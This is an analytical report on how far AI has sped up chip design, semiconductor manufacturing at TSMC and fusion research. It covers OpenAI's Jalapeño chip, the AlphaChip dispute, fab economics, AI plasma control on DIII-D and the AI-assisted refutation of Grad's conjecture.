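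AI probably also saved some time. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said human designers would have needed weeks to find some of these improvements. But weeks of work on a few circuits can't explain most of a nine-month saving, particularly if other engineers would have been doing other work in the meantime.

AI is more likely to have saved months in verification, because that takes so much of the engineers' effort. OpenAI says that AI shortened the loops in which the team changed the design, measured the result and verified it. Ho has described using hundreds of agents on verification, timing and area, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. But OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster these loops became, so the part of its claim that matters most for the schedule is the hardest to check.

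The best-known speed figure is for kernels, short programs that each carry out one of a model's core operations on the chip. AI-written kernels for selected parts of the open model GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's human experts. OpenAI notes that the figure applies only to those parts, not to the whole model. It measures how fast the kernels run, so it does not show whether AI sped up the work of writing them.

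OpenAI's work on three open models comes closer to showing that AI sped up a task. OpenAI had not planned to run these models on Jalapeño, but its team used the coding agent Codex to get them running at high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues were impressed by the pace and saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without Codex.

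### Broadcom, money and an experienced team

OpenAI attributes the nine months to its engineers designing the hardware and software together, Broadcom's expertise, and AI models that sped up parts of the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed knowledge of areas such as connectivity.

Broadcom's help could explain a large part of the saving. It makes custom chips for several companies and reuses its own logic from one chip to the next, as Tom's Hardware points out. A team that starts with tested circuits for networking and memory has much less to write and verify. A third company, Celestica, worked on the circuit boards and racks.

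The team also had relevant experience. Ho had worked on Google's TPUs, the AI chips it has made for a decade, and was leading about 40 engineers by September 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025). The same article describes a $10 billion order with Broadcom. This is an example of the demand channel, because OpenAI needed so much computing power that a new chip was worth paying for.

Shan and colleagues think the short timeline shows that AI is accelerating chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, pragmatic choices and excellent team. The timeline alone is not enough to separate these causes. They also note that Meta and Microsoft have had less success with their AI chips over a longer time. Both companies are rich, so money alone is not enough. Microsoft has also had access to OpenAI's models for years, which suggests that AI alone isn't enough either.

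Google developed its first TPU before AI could write useful code. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Norman Jouppi and colleagues, 2017) reported that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. Jalapeño will take about 22 months from first logic code to first use if OpenAI keeps to its plan. The TPU was a far simpler chip made with older technology, so Jalapeño may still be more impressive. But an expert team in a hurry could evidently beat normal schedules by a wide margin without AI.

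The date of the work is another reason for doubt, since most of it took place between February and November 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. In METR's trial from early that year, experienced programmers were slower with AI than without it. Arithmetic circuits suit AI better than most programming, because a computer can check every proposed change and measure its size. Still, it would be surprising if the models of 2025 had halved the time for the whole design.

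### How much sooner the chip arrived

The project takes about 42 months, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, when SemiAnalysis expects most of the output. If the design would have taken 18 months without AI instead of nine, the whole project would have taken 51 months, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of 51/42, or about 1.2. The design would be twice as fast, but by Amdahl's law the other 33 months limit the overall speed-up. Even if the design had taken no time, the speed-up would have been only 51/33, or about 1.5.

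The result depends on the assumptions. End-to-end development time runs until first use, which OpenAI plans for the end of 2026, so it would be about 30 months.

| End point | Design time without AI | Total with AI | Total without AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the output | 12 months | 42 months | 45 months | 1.07 |
| Most of the output | 18 months | 42 months | 51 months | 1.21 |
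| Most of the output | 24 months | 42 months | 57 months | 1.36 |
| First use | 12 months | 30 months | 33 months | 1.10 |
| First use | 18 months | 30 months | 39 months | 1.30 |
| First use | 24 months | 30 months | 45 months | 1.50 |

The rows with 12 months show the result if AI saved three months and the other causes saved the rest. This seems closer to the truth than crediting AI with all the time saved, though no one outside OpenAI has the records to confirm it.

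The calculation leaves out any time that AI saved after tape-out. If engineers would have needed another year to write the chip's software without AI, for instance, AI's effect would be larger. A comparison with Nvidia suggests that software was not the bottleneck for Jalapeño. Nvidia taped out its Rubin processor in October 2025, one month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI's software was further along than Nvidia's, yet in August 2026 Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples.

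OpenAI was also waiting for a revised version of the chip, which SemiAnalysis expects to do roughly 25 percent more work per watt than the first. In August OpenAI was still running production qualification, the tests that show whether a chip is ready to be made and used in large numbers.

The second-generation chip, which OpenAI says is deep in development, should be a better test because the team already exists and the models are far stronger. If AI was the main cause of the first chip's short schedule, the second should take clearly less than nine months from first code to tape-out, unless the team uses the extra speed to attempt a harder design.

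### The AlphaChip dispute

Google made a bolder claim about AI and chip design in 2021. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie, Ho and other colleagues, described a system that Google later named AlphaChip.

AlphaChip handles the part of physical layout that involves placing macros, which are large blocks such as memories. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time, and its score depends on estimates of how much wire the layout needs and how crowded the wires and components are. It first practises on other chip blocks, a stage called pre-training, so that it does not start from nothing on a new one. The paper's main result was that AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one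 that took human experts months.

Other researchers had trouble confirming this. Google had not released everything they needed, so Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts for their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They compared Google's method with human layouts, a commercial program from Cadence and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. These alternatives generally did as well or better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that AlphaChip was worse than all three and slower than Cadence's program. He also questioned the integrity of the original paper. *Nature*, which had published that paper, attached a warning that the results were in dispute.

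Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the pre-training and had used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for the system and half as many graphics processors. They said the team had also stopped training too early and tested the method on older kinds of chips. *Nature* removed its warning that year and published an addendum. Google had by then used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs. According to the reply, these layouts needed 3.2 percent less wire than those by human experts in one generation and 6.2 percent less in a later one.

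The reply is persuasive about the replication, because a test that leaves out pre-training can't show that a method which depends on it has failed. It is less persuasive about the original claim, because the strongest results come from Google's private designs, and nobody outside the company can try the best rival software on them. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful, but not that it cut months of work to six hours.

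Much of the dispute was about the baseline the AI was compared with. "Better than a human" may mean better than an engineer who had a week, one who had three months, or someone working without the best available software. A fair test would give the older methods as much computing time as the AI and let outsiders repeat the comparison.

The figures for Jalapeño have the same weakness. The AI-assisted circuits were 8 and 10 percent smaller than the team's initial versions, which engineers would probably have improved without AI.

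OpenAI's later work with AMD has a better baseline, because AMD had already optimised its designs heavily. The AI rewrote the logic code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. 凤凰网 reports that this improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by as much as 14 percent in the best block. By OpenAI's own estimate, this was about a year's normal progress in under five months, which would be a task speed-up of at least 2.4. For blocks of AMD's next flagship central processor, the gains were below 10 percent. AMD put some of the graphics processor changes into a chip design that it recently sent for manufacturing and is saving others for later versions. A customer's decision to manufacture the changes is stronger evidence than a benchmark.

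AMD's products may not arrive any earlier as a result. AMD aims to release new AI processors every year, so a slightly better chip on the same date is more likely. Gains like these would count as trend acceleration if AI produced them year after year, on top of what engineers would have achieved without it.

### Design agents in 2026

Chip designers buy most of their software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and all three now sell AI tools. Many of the older tools are fairly modest. Cadence's Verisium, released in 2022, uses the record of past bugs to decide which tests to run first, and it matches failed tests to recent changes in the code. The software blog youngju.dev (2026) names Synopsys's VSO.ai and Siemens' Questa as Verisium's direct competitors. Such tools let engineers run more useful tests in the same time, so they may finish sooner or find more bugs by the same deadline.

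The newer tools are agents, which use language models to write code and run other software by themselves. Cadence says that ChipStack, an agent it launched in February 2026, makes engineers up to ten times as productive at tasks such as writing code and tests. Cognichip, a start-up, says that its models can halve the time needed to develop a chip and cut the cost by three quarters. It first made such claims before it had a finished chip to show. Synopsys and OpenAI plan a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, that will operate Synopsys's design tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). The promise that engineers will deliver better chips faster so far rests on the sellers' own claims.

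These claims all come from vendors. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup on selected tasks may speed up the whole design only a little, and it would have an even smaller effect on when customers get the chip.

The most complete demonstration is by the start-up Verkor, whose agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word specification into a layout file for a whole processor core in 12 hours, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The core follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor understands. Engineers would normally need months for this work, so the speed-up on the task looks very large. But Verkor has tested the core only in simulation, and the layout is based on an academic model of a factory process instead of a real one. The core would perform about as well as a cheap laptop processor from around 2011. A language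 model could also have learned from the many public RISC-V designs.

OpenAI has tried using its GPT-6 Astra model for the same kind of task, both to improve existing RISC-V cores and to design one from a specification. Given the results, small companies will probably soon be able to design simple chips that they could not have afforded to design before. This could increase the number of chip designs, even if the most advanced chips take as long to design as before.

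The share of advanced chips that work the first time is worth watching, because every extra round through the factory adds months. Surveys by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group put this share at 32 percent in 2020, 24 percent in 2022 and 14 percent in 2024. Vendors were already selling AI tools for layout and verification during this decline, but chips were also becoming more complicated, and the share might have fallen further without those tools. The agents of 2026 are much more capable. If they catch as many bugs as their makers suggest, the share should rise once the chips engineers are now designing come back from the factory.

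## Chip manufacturing and the pace of transistor scaling

Chip designers can only use the kinds of transistor that factories can make. Smaller transistors fit more computing into the same area and usually need less power, and for half a century they were the main reason that computers improved. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its schedule is one of the first places to look for signs that AI is speeding up manufacturing. The company's published dates run to 2029 and show small gains arriving at about the same pace as in the past few years.

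### Developing a process node

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with its own transistor design, materials, machine settings and rules for the shapes designers may draw. TSMC named N7, N5, N3 and N2 after 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, and A14 after 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. Node names once referred to a real length on the chip but are now only labels.

Researchers choose the transistor structure and materials years before production begins. Engineers then develop a recipe of about a thousand steps that deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted parts. They run test wafers, find out what went wrong and change the recipe. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, so a team can finish only about four full rounds a year, though it can run many experiments side by side. The factory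 then begins "risk production", the first runs of customers' chips, when many may still fail, before moving to volume production.

The node is ready when its yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough. If defects land on the wafer at random, the yield is roughly

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61 percent of small phone chips (1 square centimetre) would work, but less than 2 percent of large AI chips (8 square centimetres). Reducing D to 0.1 raises these figures to 90 and 45 percent. Engineers therefore spend years hunting for defects.

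TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that developing a node such as A14, building the factories and reaching high output now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts" (LSEG, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC's 256-megabit memory test circuits for A14 already had a yield close to 90 percent, but volume production will not start until 2028.

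If A14 takes five to seven years to develop, TSMC began work on it between about 2021 and 2023, before AI models were of much use to engineers. The first node that TSMC could develop from start to finish with 2026 models would arrive in the early 2030s.

### The roadmap to 2029

TSMC's N2 process entered volume production at the end of 2025. Its A16 process, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and is meant for AI chips, was due in 2026, but TSMC now lists it for 2027. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, says in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) that A16 will be ready in 2026 but that customers will not want large numbers of chips until 2027. If so, the later date reflects customer demand rather than slower research.

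A14 follows in 2028. Compared with N2, it should run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. TSMC (2026) plans two successors for 2029. A12 adds the wiring on the back, and A13 is a straightforward shrink of A14 to 97 percent of its length and width, so each circuit takes up about 6 percent less area.

The table compares these steps with earlier ones. "Chip density" is TSMC's measure for a typical chip made up of 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits. The N5 figure was calculated by applying this mix to the separate gains TSMC announced for each kind of circuit.

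| Step | Start of volume production | Gain in chip density | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2018 to 2020 | about 1.5 times | about 22% |
| N5 to N3E | 2020 to late 2023 | about 1.3 times | about 8% |
| N3E to N2 | late 2023 to late 2025 | about 1.15 times | about 7% |
| N2 to A14 | late 2025 to 2028 | about 1.2 times | 6–8% |
| A14 to A13 | 2028 to 2029 | about 1.06 times | about 6% |

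Under the usual form of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows 41 percent a year. At that rate, density would have grown 16-fold in the eight years from TSMC's N5 process to its A14 process. Multiplying TSMC's figures together gives an increase of about 1.8-fold. One reason for the slower growth is that memory cells have almost stopped shrinking.

Besides increasing density, factories can get more transistors by joining several chips in one package. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest chip its machines can print, and it plans to raise this to 14 times in 2028. That would raise the number of transistors per package much faster than A14 does, but customers have to pay for the extra silicon.

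In *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, Shilov (2026) reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. AI might have helped. A simpler explanation is that N2 was TSMC's first node with nanosheet transistors and A14 is its second. In these transistors, the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. TSMC (2025) already said in April 2025 that A14's yield was ahead of schedule, and the target date has stayed at 2028 since.

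The roadmap also does without the newest lithography machines, the ones that print patterns on the wafer. The smallest feature that such a machine can print in one exposure is

R = k₁λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the printing technique. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55, as the "High-NA" machines do, reduces R from about 13 nanometres to 8. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, such a machine costs $400 million.

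Euronext reports that Intel already makes laptop chips with High-NA lithography machines. TSMC will wait until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines, also want larger masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and expect to have them in production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Even if AI helped someone invent a better machine, chipmakers might wait years until it was worth buying.

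### Cost per transistor

Moore's original observation in 1965 was about cost. The number of components per chip that made each component cheapest was rising quickly. For decades, each new manufacturing node made transistors cheaper.

Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the cost per transistor, which used to fall, is now rising. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and about $11 at A16. The cost is roughly flat until N3E and rises at N2. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the level, and puts the A16 figure between the high single digits and the low teens.

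Others date the change much earlier. Milind Shah of Google argued in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which reached volume production in about 2011. Intel told investors in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling. These claims aren't directly comparable, because Intel was talking about its own factories and cost per transistor also depends on the size of the chip, the yield and whether one counts the cost of making a wafer or the price a customer pays for it.

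The last of these matters for Bajarin's estimate, which uses wafer prices as an input. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 53 percent in 2020 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so some of the apparent increase in cost may be profit. But Bajarin also estimates that the equipment and buildings needed to make 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. That is nearly double the cost for about one and a half times the density. Transistors no longer seem to be getting much cheaper, and AI does not seem to have restored the old trend.

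### AI in the factory

The best-known use of AI in chip manufacturing is in computational lithography. Chip features are so small that light bends and blurs as it passes the mask, so a mask with the desired shape would print a different shape. Engineers have to calculate a distorted mask that prints correctly. An Nvidia executive called this calculation the largest computing workload in the semiconductor industry, according to DatacenterDynamics' *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*.

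cuLitho is Nvidia's software for doing the calculation on graphics processors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's generative AI tool delivers a radical 60X performance boost for chipmakers* (2024) describes an example in which 350 of these processors did a job 60 times faster than 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. Despite the headline, most of this gain comes from the hardware. Generative AI only doubles the speed again. It proposes a nearly perfect mask, and traditional physics methods then produce the final one, as NVIDIA explains. If a calculation used to take two weeks, the graphics processors would cut it to under six hours and AI would save less than three hours more.

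The gains at TSMC are smaller. Wccftech's *TSMC Now Pays Its Biggest Customer NVIDIA, Pulling CUDA-X Into the Fab* reports an improvement of 20 to 50 percent in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors. Even if the improvement were entirely in time, halving the time would make the task 2 times faster, far less than 60. Part of the difference is probably that cost effectiveness also includes the price of the processors.

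Faster mask calculations may also shorten the development of a new node only slightly. If engineers need ten successive rounds of new masks during a six-year project, and each calculation takes one week instead of two, they save ten weeks out of 312, or about 3 percent. Faster calculations may matter more for quality. Masks with curved shapes print more accurately but take far more computing, and better masks may help TSMC make better use of its older machines.

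AI also helps engineers tune the manufacturing process. Each step has many settings, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, and testing each combination takes time and money. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), by Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the chipmaking equipment company Lam Research, describes a controlled comparison in which engineers and algorithms competed to find a good combination of settings for a simulated hole-etching step at the lowest cost. The engineers did better at the start, while the algorithms did better at the final adjustments. Having an expert begin the work and an algorithm finish it halved the cost compared with the expert alone.

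This is better evidence than a vendor's benchmark because people and algorithms faced the same task. However, it covers only one simulated step, and a real recipe has hundreds of steps that affect one another. The algorithms were also older statistical ones, so today's models might do better.

AI can also help find defects. Inspection machines produce huge numbers of images, and a model can separate real defects from harmless marks and help engineers trace them to a particular machine. NVIDIA (2026) lists wafer inspection and process control among the jobs factories now need AI for. This is where AI could save the most time, but public figures for the effect on yield are scarce. If better analysis spared TSMC two rounds of test wafers at three months each, a six-year project would finish six months sooner. That speed-up of about 1.09 is much larger than the one from masks.

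### Eighteen times as many researchers

TSMC's slow progress has to be judged against the rising research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they treated the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors had grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s. The paper measures effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since transistor growth had stayed about the same, each researcher must have been contributing about one eighteenth as much to it. Research productivity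 had therefore fallen by nearly 7 percent a year, or by half every decade.

The 18-fold figure is rough because it depends on which companies' spending one includes and how much of that spending went toward making transistors smaller. But the direction of the change is hard to dispute, and recent figures are consistent with it. TSMC's research spending rose from about $3.7 billion in 2020 to about $6.4 billion in 2024, while its density gains stayed far below those of the 2010s.

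If productivity keeps falling at that rate, a tool that makes every researcher 40 percent more productive would offset only about five years of decline. To hold growth steady with the same number of researchers, AI would have to make them about 7 percent more productive every year. AI models are improving much faster than that, but researchers' productivity may not keep up because they spend much of their time waiting for wafers.

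Growth in transistor density has slowed, so whatever AI has contributed so far has been too little to prevent the slowdown. Estimating how much slower growth would have been without AI would require knowing how many test wafers and working hours each node took, which TSMC does not disclose.

### What AI's money pays for

The evidence for the demand channel is much clearer. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, citing demand for AI. In October, it kept that budget and raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It has nearly 20 factories under construction. It is also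 adding new factories for its 3-nanometre node, although it normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its planned capacity.

Most of this money buys more chips rather than better ones, but it can still affect the pace of scaling, since new nodes need customers who will pay for them. Bajarin argues that without AI, the rising cost per transistor would have drastically slowed scaling or even paused it. That is plausible for A16 and A12, which TSMC designed for AI and similar work. It is less convincing for N2, which TSMC began developing well before the AI boom and which phone makers also wanted.

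The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* that work on TSMC's A14 factory in Taichung is about six months ahead of plan. The first building should be finished in April 2027, and test production will follow. TSMC's official date for volume production is still 2028, so the early factory may give engineers more time to improve the yield without bringing the chips to customers any sooner.

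In memory chips, the AI boom has so far mostly raised prices. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, and warned that expensive components were hurting sales of consumer devices. While supply is this short, buyers don't benefit from the lower costs that a learning curve would predict as production grows. The profits could pay for faster development later. SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, aims to use High-NA machines in mass production in 2028, two years before TSMC.

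## Fusion plasma control, theory and reactor construction

Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that sells electricity, so the question for fusion is whether AI will help build the first one sooner. AI already helps physicists control plasmas, and in autumn 2026 it helped them refute a 59-year-old conjecture about the magnetic fields that hold plasmas in place. But the best-funded private reactor project is about two years behind the schedule its builders announced in 2021.

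### From plasma to power plant

Most planned fusion plants would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, which carries away about four fifths of the energy. Nuclei repel one another, so engineers have to heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles.

Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so magnets can keep a plasma away from the walls. The lines usually run around a ring and must twist as they go, because particles would otherwise soon drift out. In a tokamak, much of the twist comes from a large electric current in the plasma. This current can become unstable, and the plasma may then lose its heat within milliseconds and damage the machine. In a stellarator, external magnets produce the twist. Stellarators are steadier but harder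 to design. *ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes stellarator design as a search over many variables that needs compute-heavy simulations and a lot of expertise.

Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. "Net fusion energy" means a Q above 1. Only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, has achieved this, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The facility compresses its fuel with lasers instead of confining it with magnets.

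A power plant needs a much higher Q. Let η be the share of its heat that the plant turns into electricity, and ε the share of the heaters' electricity that reaches the plasma. The plant covers the cost of its own heating only if

η(Q + 1) > 1/ε

If η is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, Q has to exceed 4. Pumps and refrigerators raise the requirement further, and the plant also needs some electricity left to sell.

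A company that reaches net energy must still build turbines, walls that survive the neutrons and a system for making tritium. It then has to get a licence, connect to the grid and keep the plant running for most of the year.

### Teaching software to hold a plasma

The best-known early success of AI in fusion was on TCV, a small tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. Engineers normally shape the plasma with several controllers that they design and tune by hand. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these with a single neural network in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained the network in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in the right place and shape. On the real machine, it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held several difficult configurations, including two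 separate plasmas at once.

In a 2023 follow-up, the team reported errors in the plasma's shape up to 65 percent smaller and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. This is a task speed-up of at least 3, but only over the team's own earlier method. Conventional controllers could already produce most of these shapes.

The next advance was predicting tearing modes, instabilities in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin, forming "islands" through which heat escapes. In 2024 a Princeton team trained a model on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported that the model could forecast tearing modes up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gave an AI controller time to change the heating and the plasma's shape.

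Most such controllers were one-off demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have now built a common system for running them, called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). The preprint *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and the paper appeared in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026.

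PACMAN repeats four steps, usually every 5 to 50 milliseconds:

1. **Read the instruments.** PACMAN collects the plasma's shape and current, along with its temperature, density and rotation at different depths. Some instruments take a million measurements a second. PACMAN also checks for missing or impossible readings.
2. **Run the models.** Each model turns the readings into something useful, such as the probability of an instability.
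3. **Choose a response.** A controller can change the power of the neutral beams (fast atoms that heat the plasma and make it spin), the power and aim of the microwaves, the gas supply, the plasma's shape or the currents in extra coils.
4. **Check the commands.** PACMAN keeps every command within fixed limits. If two controllers send conflicting commands, it carries out neither and alerts the operators.

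A controller also does nothing if an instrument it relies on has failed. Rothstein and colleagues admit that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than taking a bad action, and suggest that a later version could safely shut down the plasma instead.

They describe five experiments on DIII-D:

| Goal | What PACMAN adjusted | Time the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a pressure target and form internal barriers to heat loss | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
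| Prevent tearing modes | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of heat from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Control temperature, density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

In the pressure experiment, a network trained by reinforcement learning set the heating by itself, within the safety limits. The tearing-mode controller is more cautious. When the estimated probability of a tear rises above 10 percent, it aims one microwave source at the layer where the tear would form. Above 20 percent, it aims a second source there too.

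The model for edge bursts gives a median warning of about 100 milliseconds and passes its prediction to a separate controller. It may be the most valuable of the five, because physicists don't understand these bursts well enough to write a simple predictive model. The team instead trained it on more than a decade of experiments. The fourth controller identifies waves that can throw fast particles out of the plasma, then changes the beam power in proportion to the waves' strength. The fifth predicts how the plasma will evolve and calculates the best combination of heating and gas. It controlled density and rotation at 33 points across the plasma.

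PACMAN is too slow for the fastest failures, in which the whole plasma lurches up or down in less than a millisecond. Rothstein and colleagues call the experiments successful, but they don't compare the results with those of DIII-D's ordinary controllers or say how much sooner physicists finished any research. Better control could speed up research by reducing failed experiments and time spent on repairs.

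These methods will be harder to use in a power plant. DIII-D has dozens of instruments with a clear view of the plasma, whereas a plant will have room for fewer, and neutrons will damage those close to the plasma. A new reactor also starts without ten years of past experiments to train on. Training controllers in a simulator avoids this second problem only if the simulator is accurate for a plasma that nobody has made before.

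### Grad's conjecture

AI's contribution to fusion theory has been more dramatic, though probably less useful. When a plasma is at rest, the magnetic force balances the pressure pushing outwards:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p, with ∇ · B = 0

Here B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. The pressure is therefore constant along each field line. For good confinement, the surfaces of constant pressure should form nested rings, with the highest pressure at the centre.

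Such solutions are well known for a perfectly round ring, where the equations reduce to two dimensions, but stellarators don't have this symmetry. In 1967 the physicist Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions with varying pressure don't exist without some special symmetry. The problem is that on some surfaces, field lines close on themselves after a whole number of turns. Each closed line imposes an extra condition on the solution, and such surfaces normally lie arbitrarily close to every other surface. Without symmetry to satisfy all these conditions, it seemed that the pressure would have to be constant.

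Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor were the first to refute Grad's conjecture (*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, 2026). They began in July 2026, set up the problem and wrote a detailed plan for the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 filled in the technical details and wrote a version that Lean could check. Their counterexamples look little like a stellarator. The magnetic field is zero along the centre of the ring-shaped plasma, and elsewhere the field lines circle the ring the short way without travelling along its length.

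Later in September, Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland used GPT-6 Astra Pro to find much simpler solutions and checked all the equations by hand. *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gives formulas that use only elementary functions. Landreman credits the earlier paper with refuting the conjecture.

One of his two families of solutions is easy to derive. It starts with a known solution for a round ring, in which a point that moves along a field line at a speed equal to the field strength obeys

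x″ = −x, y″ = −y, z″ = −4z

These are the equations of a weight on three springs. Now stretch the whole field by one factor in the x direction and another in the y direction. Multiplying an oscillation by a constant leaves its frequency unchanged, so the stretched field lines obey the same three equations. The left-hand sides are the components of (B · ∇)B, which therefore equals −∇Q, where Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2 (a different Q from the power ratio). A standard identity then gives

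(∇ × B) × B = (B · ∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2) = −∇(Q + |B|²/2)

The right-hand side is the gradient of a single function, so a pressure of p = constant − Q − |B|²/2 balances the magnetic force exactly. Stretching by constant factors also keeps ∇ · B at zero. The pressure surfaces are still nested, but they now surround a different field line. That line rises and falls twice on its way around the ring, so the ring no longer looks the same from every side. Each field line winds around the short way twice for every trip around the long way.

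The starting solution dates from 1968, and a physicist could have written the rest of the argument on one page at any time since. As with the Jacobian conjecture, AI seems to have been most useful for finding something that was easy to check once found.

Newspapers and websites oversimplified the story. *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) credits Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in its web address, with shattering the conjecture in a few hours, but the conjecture had already been disproved by then. In *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 4 agents to generalise Landreman's formulas. Landreman, one of the paper's four authors, had suggested the problem in his own earlier paper. The new solutions lack stellarator symmetry, a half-turn symmetry that most stellarator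 designs have.

More results followed in November. *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026) describes solutions whose shape repeats any number of times around the ring. Gemini 4 agents found them with guidance from the authors. De Lacy and Sato (2026), in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, constructed a solution with no symmetry. Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type*, found solutions in which the ring is tied in a knot. At least six papers on the question, which had been open for 59 years, appeared in about two months.

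None of this changes the design of a reactor. Landreman calls it "reassuring" for stellarators that such fields exist in principle, and expects the formulas to be useful for testing software. Some of the main design programs already assumed nested surfaces, and the large German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X has run since 2015. Exact solutions can expose errors in a program, particularly for shapes without stellarator symmetry, which need twice as many numbers to describe and have had few test cases. The formulas leave out much of what a stellarator needs to work, such as practical coils and low turbulence.

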